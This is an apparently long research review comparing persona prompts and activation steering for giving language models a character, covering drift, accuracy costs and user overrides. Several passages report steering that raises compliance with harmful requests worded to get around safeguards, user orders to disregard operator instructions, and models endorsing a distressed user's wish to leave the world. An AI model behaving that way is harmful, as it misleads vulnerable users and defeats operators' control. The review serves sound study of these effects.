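The accuracy figures look good mainly because most people give similar answers to many questions. The correlations, which measure how well the model can tell one person from another, are weak. Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality made the model almost no more accurate than it was with age, sex, politics and a few other facts. The questions may explain some of the shortfall, since even a close friend might struggle to guess someone's opinion of hiring algorithms.

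Earlier results were more favorable. Peng and colleagues describe a study that based its imitations on two-hour interviews. The imitations matched people's answers to a standard US social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they took it again later. The study also reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, and an imitation can do well on that measure by giving popular answers.

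Giving a model exact trait scores doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), four models completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Giving the models the users' posts did not consistently help, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with very high or very low scores. When the prompt included the person's actual Big Five scores, GPT-4's answers matched them fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, but the models as a group were inconsistent. All four were older models, well behind the best of late 2026.

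Questionnaires also leave out how a person talks. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?*, using friends as judges. They built an imitation of Wellyanto from ten years of messages, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the program retrieved 50 relevant passages from the messages and put them in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro. About 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens were old messages, and about 400 were personality scores.

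A friend, acting as judge, then chatted with two anonymous players and had to say which one was Wellyanto. The judges chose the program in 7 of 10 games when the other player was a friend pretending to be him, and they chose Wellyanto in 13 of 20 games when he played against the program himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment can't show that the program is more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he is. The task was hard even without AI, since judges in all-human games among other groups of friends found the right person in only 17 of 30.

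The judges' comments are more informative. The program exaggerated Wellyanto's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, though Wellyanto would have. One judge who correctly identified Wellyanto cited his mention of New Orleans, where they had been together for a bachelor party. The program had the same exchange in its input but didn't pick up on the connection. The prompt may partly explain these failures, because it told the model to stay on topic. But it also told the model not to repeat messages, and the model repeated them anyway.

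The exaggeration may have inflated the scores for public figures. Bas and Novak point out that a judge model may rate a caricature above a subtler portrayal. For example, a model prompted to play Marie Curie could mention radium in every answer and score 89 without resembling her.

Researchers have also made vectors for individual people. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) computes a style vector from a person's texts, using two passes through the model for each text. A single vector represents the person's style as constant, but an editor probably writes differently to a nervous beginner than to an old friend. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore combines one vector for a person's stable habits with others for particular contexts, and retrieves the ones that fit while the model is writing.

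Both methods aim at writing style, the part of a person that a vector should be able to reach if Bas and Novak's explanation is right. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study of fine-tuning, the Individual Turing Test, that found a similar division. Fine-tuning on someone's messages captured their everyday chat style better, while retrieving messages into the prompt did better on their opinions and preferences.

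This suggests giving the editor its style with a vector made from the letters, and its opinions with a prompt containing the relevant letters. Wellyanto's game would be a good test of this. One player would be a version of the editor that uses only the prompt, the other would be a version that also uses the vector, and authors who have worked with the editor for years would judge.

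## What does each method cost in coherence, accuracy, safety and computing?

Steering can make text incoherent and change behavior unrelated to the trait, especially at high strengths. Persona prompts usually leave the text coherent, but they can lower accuracy on factual questions by several points. Either method can change how often a model refuses requests. Steering needs almost no extra computing, but users of closed models usually can't do it because they have no access to the activations.

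### Why strong steering damages text

The layers after the steered one learned during training to process the activations that ordinary text produces. In the two-number example, a strength of 10 raised the first number to 21, far above the average of 3 for flattering responses, and training did not determine what the later layers should do with such a value.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that fits this explanation. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six traits, including sycophancy and humor. Coherence fell in both directions, but earlier and faster when they amplified a trait, which takes the model further from its usual output. The incoherent responses often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for emotional traits.

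A constant vector also makes text worse because it steers every token, including those where the trait is irrelevant. Herbster and colleagues tried to avoid this by steering only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in Llama 3.3 70B many neutral tokens fell on that side too. One version of their method also steered these neutral tokens, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, dropped by 16 percentage points. The version that moves a token to its mirror image across the boundary stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model.

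The size of the corrections probably explains the difference. Suppose the boundary is at 2, the candid average is 1, and a neutral token has a first number of 2.2. Moving the token to the candid average shifts it by 1.2, while reflecting it across the boundary to 1.8 shifts it by only 0.4. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues use to keep a model near the assistant persona, likewise changes an activation only when it passes a limit.

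Another safeguard is to stop steering after a set number of tokens. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, steered Gemma 3 12B toward odd styles so that competitors would learn less from training their own models on its answers. In one style, which opens with an unrelated digression, the model rambled without end when steering had no limit, but finished the digression and solved the problem when steering stopped after 100 tokens.

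Steering can also make an answer wrong without making it incoherent. Ngo and Chattopadhyay steered the model toward a terse "scratchpad" style, and strengthened the effect by also steering ten tokens of the prompt. In one of their test problems, someone who earns $12 an hour babysits for 50 minutes. The correct pay is 12 × 50/60 = $10, but the steered model rounded 50/60 to 0.83 and answered 12 × 0.83 = $9.96. A judge that rates only coherence would probably miss such an error. This is a single example, however, and their final settings had little effect on the model's overall accuracy.

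A standard exam can also miss severe damage to the text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy changed by at most half a point for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had collapsed. Herbster and colleagues' 16-point drop may differ from this result because they steered every token, including those of the exam question, while Izawa and colleagues steered only the response. An exam answer can be a single letter, so errors have little chance to accumulate. An operator should therefore test a vector on whole reviews.

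Steering may harm factual recall more than logic. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text stayed mostly fluent at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and got clearly worse from 0.8. Performance on factual tasks fell sharply, while formal logic often held up better. Trait vectors may do less harm to factual recall, because the paper's method suppresses what an argument is about so that the model judges only its logic.

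### Steered answers to school questions

In Bas and Novak's comparison, steered answers scored a little over half as high for coherence as prompted ones, but a coherence score doesn't measure how good an answer is. Wu and Henriksson measured quality more directly, using ten short-answer questions in science and English for grades 8 to 10. They steered three models toward each of seven traits and its opposite, at a strength of 2. GPT-5.2 graded the answers using each question's own rubric, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

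| Model | Most damaging trait | Change in grade | Significant changes, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Humorous | −0.420 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Evil | −0.443 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Hallucinating | −0.063 | 0 |

Steering toward a trait changed the average grade by 0.172 in Qwen3 4B and by 0.021 in Qwen3 32B. This doesn't establish that larger models resist steering better, because Wu and Henriksson used the raw vectors, and the same strength may be a smaller push relative to the larger model's activations.

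Some of the lost quality comes from the trait itself, because an answer that makes up facts deserves a lower grade. But steering Qwen3 4B toward the opposite traits also lowered the grades, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most damaging. Being more factual seems unlikely to make an answer worse, so the vectors probably disturbed the model in ways that had little to do with the trait. The steered answers contained invented evidence and contradictions, and sometimes the model's planning notes.

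English answers worsened more than science answers. In Qwen3 4B, the average change was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science, and answers to questions about literature were especially affected. This is a concern for the draft reviewer, whose work is much closer to literary analysis than to explaining how substances cross a cell membrane.

Wu and Henriksson also had the steered models grade 4,500 answers, a task even closer to reviewing. Models steered toward "evil" or "impolite" graded more harshly, and those steered toward "good" or "optimistic" graded more leniently. The changes were at most 0.03 in the Qwen models, but steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its average grade by 0.233, from 0.525.

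Within each model, the shift was about the same for every type of simulated student, so a harsh grader lowered all the grades without getting better at finding weak answers. A reviewer steered toward impoliteness could likewise judge every draft more harshly and be no better at identifying the bad ones. Wu and Henriksson suggest having the steered model grade some answers that people have already graded, then correcting for any shift or rejecting the vector. They did not test persona prompts on these tasks, so it is unknown whether a prompt for the same trait would have reduced grading accuracy less.

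### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream is a poor place to add a steering vector. The stream also carries information about facts and grammar, so steering there can amplify unrelated information along with the trait.

Each layer of a model contains attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens, followed by a network that processes each token separately. Izawa and colleagues looked for a narrower place to steer by tracing the persona vectors through the layers. The vectors' direction changed sharply after the attention heads of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, the same three heads contributed most to all six traits.

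They then compared steering these three heads with steering elsewhere. For each location, they found the highest trait score that steering there could produce at each level of coherence from 80 upward, and averaged those scores. For humor in Qwen, the average was 17.8 at the usual point in the residual stream, 28.9 at the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and 60.7 at the three heads. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, where the exceptions were attempts to increase evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

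Izawa and colleagues tested whether steering could reduce a trait by prompting the models to show it and then subtracting the vector. Steering the three heads scored 91.4 for suppressing sycophancy in Qwen and 91.5 in Llama. For suppressing humor in Llama, steering the heads scored 100.0, compared with 40.7 at the usual point. But steering the residual stream slightly earlier, right after the attention heads, scored 94.0, so most of that improvement did not require finding the three heads.

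Persona prompts seem to work through the same components. When Izawa and colleagues switched off these heads and similar ones in two other layers of Qwen, prompts produced much less of the trait, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

The method may be harder to use in larger models, because heads of this kind were spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A judge model assigned the coherence scores. Three people agreed with it in about 92% of comparisons, but these were easy comparisons, each between a response rated above 80 and one rated between 10 and 30.

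### Changes in other behavior

Steering can change behaviors it was not meant to change, even when the text stays coherent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made vectors for about 50 behaviors in each of three open models and used only strengths that did not degrade the text. A judge rated every response for 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. Each vector significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviors, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

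A single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for 64% of the variation in these effects. So a vector for concise reviews would probably also make the reviewer explain less.

Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one the operator adds, so it can't predict both results, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects. Ong and colleagues did better by using only unsteered text to estimate how a vector's effect changes as it passes through the later layers. For the large effects it flagged, this method correctly predicted 68 to 78% of the time whether the behavior would increase or decrease.

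Changes in refusals are the most serious side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits not obviously related to refusal in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors made the models comply with many more harmful requests, especially requests worded to get around their safeguards, while others made them comply with fewer. The compliance rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points and fell by as much as 50. One vector that strengthened safety behavior also made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

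Steering toward sycophancy generally weakened safety behavior, so subtracting a sycophancy vector might strengthen it. A model steered this way to be a blunt reviewer might then refuse to review harmless crime novels. This is only a guess, because the comparison of false refusals covered just two vectors, neither for sycophancy.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to overlap between a vector and the direction associated with refusal. In five of the six models, the overlap strongly predicted a vector's effect on safety (correlations of −0.92 to −0.95). Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect by only about 15 to 25%, so overlap explains only part of it. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their data. The two studies used mostly different models, and Li and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues rated refusal across mostly ordinary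 ones. Both results may be right, but a small overlap does not show that a vector is safe. The operator still has to test the steered model on requests it should refuse and requests it should answer.

### What persona prompts cost

Telling a model that it is an expert can make it less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. They suspect that the persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts, but they did not test this.

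In another simple example, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36, since only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3. With a math persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

The personas raised scores for writing and role-play, and for extracting information from a text, where the gain was 0.65 on a ten-point scale. Scores for coding fell by the same amount. A "safety monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Longer descriptions gave the largest gains in safety and the largest losses in accuracy. A detailed persona for the reviewer might improve the tone and format of the reviews but make the model worse at spotting a historical error in a novel.

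Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found less harm from expert personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Performance improved or did not change significantly in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The milder result is likely due in part to their short prompts, which were often a single sentence such as "You are an expert in math." But Hu and colleagues' shortest personas still reduced accuracy, so length can't be the full explanation.

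Irrelevant details were a bigger problem. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst result among twelve names or six colors, so some drop was likely by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain one that large. Their attempts to make models ignore such details worked only for the largest models. An operator who gives the reviewer a name and a few hobbies for charm should check that the reviews don't get worse.

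Persona prompts can also make models refuse tasks, more often for some personas than for others. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) asked 16 open models to take on 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and do tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. Averaged over the models and the two more sensitive tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for a Black persona, 12.34% for a white one and 4.32% for a man with no other attribute given.

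The choice of model affected refusals more than the persona did. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona and about 75% without one. Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly ever refused, but in Gemma 2 9B, personas raised refusals from almost nothing to 13%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. They counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI", a method that also counts responses where the model only says it has no personal opinions.

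These prompting studies all used older open models, and their results may not apply even to other small models. Hu and colleagues found that every persona, relevant or not, improved reasoning and coding in two models trained on a larger model's written reasoning.

### Access and computing

Anyone who can send text to a model can try a persona prompt. As Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe, customers of a closed model usually send a prompt and receive text, and never see the weights or activations. The company that runs the model can steer it, but customers can't unless the company offers steering as a feature. To use a persona vector, an operator will therefore usually have to run an open model. If the best reviewer is a closed model, giving it up may be a bigger drawback than any loss of coherence.

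For someone who has access, the calculation itself is trivial. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding a vector at one layer means changing 8,192 numbers per token, while the model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications. Any slowdown comes mainly from the software. Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured the speed of Gemma 3 12B on 20 math problems in two common programs for running models:

| Program | Unsteered | Steered |
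|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21.5 tokens per second | 19.3 tokens per second |
| vLLM | 26.7 tokens per second | 26.8 tokens per second |

Steering slowed generation by about 10% in Hugging Face and made no real difference in vLLM, which is designed for serving many users. Generating 20 answers took 18% longer with steering (236 seconds instead of 200), mainly because the steered answers were longer, averaging 314 tokens instead of 247. The paper lists these as Hugging Face times, but 20 answers of 314 tokens would take 325 seconds at the Hugging Face speed of 19.3 tokens per second. The times fit the vLLM speeds much better.

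A persona prompt adds a different kind of work, because the model has to process it in every conversation. A 500-token prompt adds 500,000 input tokens over 1,000 reviews. Serving software can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the results for a shared prompt and reusing them across conversations. The stored results still take up memory, and the model still uses them to compute each new token. These demands are small for a short description of a reviewer, but much larger for something like the 31,000-token prompt that Wellyanto and colleagues used to imitate one person.

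Making a vector also takes little computing. Ngo and Chattopadhyay needed 281 seconds on one graphics processor to make the vectors for all four of their styles, using 200 pairs of responses for each. That time doesn't include the further experiments they ran to choose the layers and strengths. Checking for side effects can take far more work. To map the effects of about 50 vectors, Ong and colleagues generated roughly 128,000 responses per model and had a judge rate each one for 67 behaviors, or more than 8 million ratings per model.

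## Does the character last through a long conversation?

A character set up with a prompt usually weakens as the conversation goes on, even when nobody asks for a change. Reminding the model of its persona slows this weakening, called persona drift, but doesn't stop it. The limited evidence so far doesn't show that steered characters reliably last longer, even though a steering vector is applied with the same strength at every turn.

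### Asking the same question at every turn

Researchers can measure drift by asking the model the same question at several points in a conversation. The question could affect later replies, so they ask it in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One prompt was "Always reply in French". Its test question was what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program checked whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds (one message from each side per round). It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt.

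Ko and Geiping found a similar effect between newer models in 20-turn debates. Each model settled into a typical style when it debated itself, and models debating each other moved toward their partner's style by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' style, while GPT-4.1 nano readily shifted toward its partner's. A model acting as a reviewer might similarly start to sound like the writer it is reviewing.

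A program can't check a personality as easily as it can check for French. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated people seeking advice and asked each one three fixed questions, about their values, how they cope with stress and what motivates them. They asked before the conversation began and again during it, each time in a separate call to the model. An embedding model then turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and they calculated

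> drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

If the two answers had the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the drift would be 0.04.

Some of the drift in these simulations came from confusion about who was speaking. Chat models are trained on conversations between a "user" and an "assistant", and those labels can mislead a model that is playing the user. Luo and Laban relabeled the history so that each model saw its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. This reduced average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. It also eliminated cases where one speaker took over the other's role, which human readers had found in 9 to 82% of conversations with the usual labels. Experiments in which a model plays the user may therefore overstate how much a character drifts with a human user.

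Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models still gave answers that fit their persona when asked directly, while their spontaneous behavior moved away from it. Scoring the reviews is therefore safer than asking the reviewer about itself.

### Does the model stop attending to the prompt?

The best-known explanation for drift is that the persona prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. When a model computes its next token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If it divided the weight evenly, a 100-token persona prompt would get 10% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000.

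Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention going to the system prompt for one attention head of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were divided evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen during replies too, so text from the other speaker seems to matter more than length. They point out that falling attention and drift occur together, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

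They then tried increasing the prompt's share of attention. Their method replaces a share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the weight on all other tokens to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 70B followed its prompt more closely, but its accuracy on MMLU fell as the intervention got stronger. This shows that attention to the prompt affects the character. It is weaker evidence about the cause of drift, because extra attention could strengthen a character that had faded for some other reason.

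Newer results on the default assistant are harder to explain by a slow loss of attention. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of people programming with AI agents. They copied one session at 12 points and asked 23 models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

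In 17 of the 23 models, answers after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like they were. Length alone can't explain this, since the filler was just as long. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterward. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause is probably the kind of text in the conversation and not its particular history. However, a model learns its default character in training and doesn't need a prompt to keep it, so attention to the prompt could still matter more for a character that exists only there, such as the blunt reviewer.

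### Reminding the model who it is

The simplest remedy is to repeat the persona prompt. Leins and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and the student spoke in half of them. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

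Each reminder was either the full persona prompt, two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, or a correction written by another model. To write the correction, that model compared the latest symptom ratings with those from the first four turns and described what to change in two to four sentences. Reminders came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value. Each one stayed in the conversation for only one reply.

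| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the student lost almost three-quarters of the initial score, so persona drift remains a problem in models far more capable than Llama 2. Reminders given only after drift had occurred worked no better overall than scheduled ones, and the content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing.

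The 87% covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could start. With specific corrections, the student's score then fell by about 0.32 points every four turns, or 1.6 points by the end. The total loss was 7.7 points, so most of the loss came before the first reminder. Starting reminders earlier might therefore help considerably, though the experiment didn't test that.

The specific corrections also had an unfair advantage. The model that wrote them saw ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could target exactly what the judges would rate. An operator who used this method for the reviewer should check the result with a different measure, such as whether the reviewer still mentions planted plot holes.

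The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. When the full prompt was used as the reminder on the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four-turn intervals that contained a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the others. Those other intervals include the steep early decline. Giving five reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

Ding and colleagues had more success with the default assistant. They inserted one short exchange that restated the model's identity and demonstrated the desired kind of answer. This restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect did not noticeably fade. Results with placebo exchanges suggest that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. Returning to a character learned in training may also be easier than maintaining one given only in a prompt.

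### A prompt and a vector over 30 turns

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, compared prompting and steering directly over long conversations. They used six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. They made each role's vector by contrasting answers under the role prompt with answers under the model's default prompt. They then held 18 conversations of 30 turns under each condition. A judge model scored how well each answer fit the role, from 0 to 3:

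| Model | Method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 2.44 | 2.24 |

In Qwen, the steered role declined a little more slowly than the prompted one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). With both methods combined, the role started strongest but then declined faster, to the level of the prompt alone. In Llama, the steered roles probably declined more slowly only because the vector barely produced them to begin with.

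One hint in favor of steering comes from the last five turns in Qwen, where the share of answers fully in role was 13 percentage points higher with the vector than with the prompt (p = 0.04). But Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose that window after seeing their first results, and they treat the lead as only suggestive. They also cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which steering in the residual stream got worse over ten turns.

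A steered role can fade even though the vector never changes. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether this may happen because the model reread its earlier answers without steering at each turn. Keeping the steered activations from earlier turns made no clear difference to the rate of decline. The shared-belief theory of Bigelow and colleagues suggests another reason: the vector's contribution is fixed, while the conversation keeps adding evidence, some of it for other speakers. The vector would then raise the starting point without slowing the decline. This fits the results for the vector alone fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the combination faded faster in Qwen.

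The study was small, with one judge and two older models, and its roles were close to ordinary assistant work. It did not test traits that go against the assistant's usual manner, such as bluntness.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how the default assistant drifts, using a direction they call the Assistant Axis. To find it, they took the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted its average activations over the roles it had fully played. A high value on this axis means the model is close to its default character. The axis nearly coincides with the main direction along which their 275 roles differ.

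Three other models then played users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Questions with a clear task kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

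The wording of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reading of the assistant's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reading. So the position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that drift doesn't simply build up as a conversation gets longer. By this measure, most of a reviewer's work would be safe, but a writer in despair over a rejected novel could still shift the model's position.

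Across all the roles, the farther the model was from the assistant end, the more harmful its answers tended to be in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance doesn't always mean harm. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far, yet it was more likely to answer harmful questions as the demon.

### Capping

Lu and colleagues' activation capping corrects an activation only when its reading along the axis falls below a limit τ:

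> h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If v = (0, 1) and τ = 1, the activation (4, 1.5) has a reading of 1.5, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (4, 0.4) has a reading of 0.4, so the minimum is −0.6 and the correction raises the reading just to τ, giving (4, 1).

Lu and colleagues set the limit at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses. This was close to the average for the default assistant, so capping there probably changes many tokens in ordinary replies too. They applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, because they needed several layers at once to get a useful effect.

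With the best settings, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the harmful answers came from prompts that deliberately gave the model a bad character, so the figure doesn't measure protection against gradual drift.

The evidence on whether capping limits gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a user was developing a theory of AI consciousness, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples are encouraging, but Lu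 and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and a model or a researcher played the user.

### Which remedy suits which character?

Capping along the Assistant Axis is useful only if the operator wants a character close to the assistant. It would make a villain less convincing. It also wouldn't necessarily keep a reviewer blunt, because a flattering reviewer can still be close to the assistant.

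The same formula can limit any trait, though. Replacing "min" with "max" makes it set an upper limit, which an operator could apply to the flattery vector. Suppose that the reviewer's flattery reading rises from 1, the candid average, to 3 during a conversation. A constant push of −1 would change this to a rise from 0 to 2, which is too low at the start and too high at the end. A cap at 1.5 would leave readings below 1.5 unchanged and reduce higher ones to 1.5. Capping therefore looks better suited to drift than a constant vector, provided that the reading controls the flattery. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on single traits.

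Reminders need no access to the model's activations and work for any character the operator can describe. Their main drawback is the extra text. Repeating a 500-token prompt at each of 20 turns adds 10,000 tokens if the copies stay in the conversation. Leins and colleagues' results suggest that a short correction aimed at the trait that has slipped would work better than repeating the full prompt, but they needed four judge models to identify that trait. An operator with access to the activations could try using persona vectors instead, measuring flattery with one and harshness with another, and write the reminder based on those measurements.

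## Can a user talk the model out of the character?

A user can often override a persona prompt by telling the model to ignore it. Trained steering vectors have resisted this better, but they can also fail, and the clearest evidence comes from tests of simple rules rather than characters. Resistance also has a drawback, since a reviewer that ignores its users may ignore them when they are right.

### The argument for vectors

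When a writer complains that the blunt reviewer is cruel and orders it to be encouraging, that order and the persona prompt are text in the same input, and the model's reply depends on how it weights the two. With steering, the program instead adds a vector at a middle layer, after the earlier layers have processed the writer's message. A constant vector adds the same push whatever the message was. Users don't control the residual stream, so an instruction they type can't directly change what the program adds there. Ngo and Chattopadhyay make this argument for their style vectors.

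The argument relies on the unstated premise that text can't counteract the vector inside the model. In the two-number example, steering at a strength of −0.5 changes the activation (1, 2) to (0, 2). If the writer's complaint raises the first number from 1 to 3, the steered activation becomes (2, 2). That is further in the flattering direction than the original, unsteered activation, so the writer has undone the steering without changing the vector.

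Text does move activations this way. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicts more than half of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Bigelow and colleagues tested text against steering more directly by filling the input with examples of a persona's answers. With the longest inputs, Llama 3.1 8B gave the persona's answers nearly every time at every steering strength they tested, even when the steering pushed against the persona.

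By their formula, a vector that opposes what the user wants raises the number of examples the user needs, but enough examples can always overcome it. A single order to be encouraging contains no examples, so it is hard to say how much it should count in the formula.

### Can text cancel a vector exactly?

Prompts and vectors both affect later tokens through attention heads, which take a weighted average of what they read from earlier tokens. Suppose a head reads the value 1 from the last token of the writer's message, with weight 1, and the value 5 from an added instruction, with weight 3. Their total weight is 4, and their weighted average is (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 4. Without the instruction, the head would produce the same output if a vector changed the message's last token so that the head read the value 4 from it, with weight 4.

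Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that such a vector exists for a single attention head. The main condition is that the amount of attention a token gets can be changed without changing what the head reads from it. The match is exact only for some of the later tokens that might read this one. For the rest, the possible error grows with their distance from that group. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof shows that a vector can imitate text at one point in the model, but an override needs text that cancels a vector.

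*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) addresses that case by proving that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. A user therefore almost certainly can't find words that exactly restore the unsteered model's activations. But the writer only needs activations close enough to produce praise, and the paper leaves open how close text can get. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether vectors resist users in practice.

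### Rules under pressure

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with their RePS vectors, which they had trained on pairs of answers with and without a concept. They tried to keep a concept out of the model's answers, either by instructing the model to avoid it or by applying the vector with a negative strength. They scored answers as in AxBench, where the maximum is 2, but reversed the concept rating, so that an answer that left the concept out completely got a 2.

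In the test without pressure, another language model had rewritten the requests to invite the concept, but the main text mentions no order to ignore the operator. (A caption describes this test as an override attempt too, which is probably a mistake.) In the override test, users told the model to disregard its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues placed the operator's instruction either before or after the user's request:

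| Model | No pressure: prompt | No pressure: vector | Override: prompt before request | Override: prompt after request | Override: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

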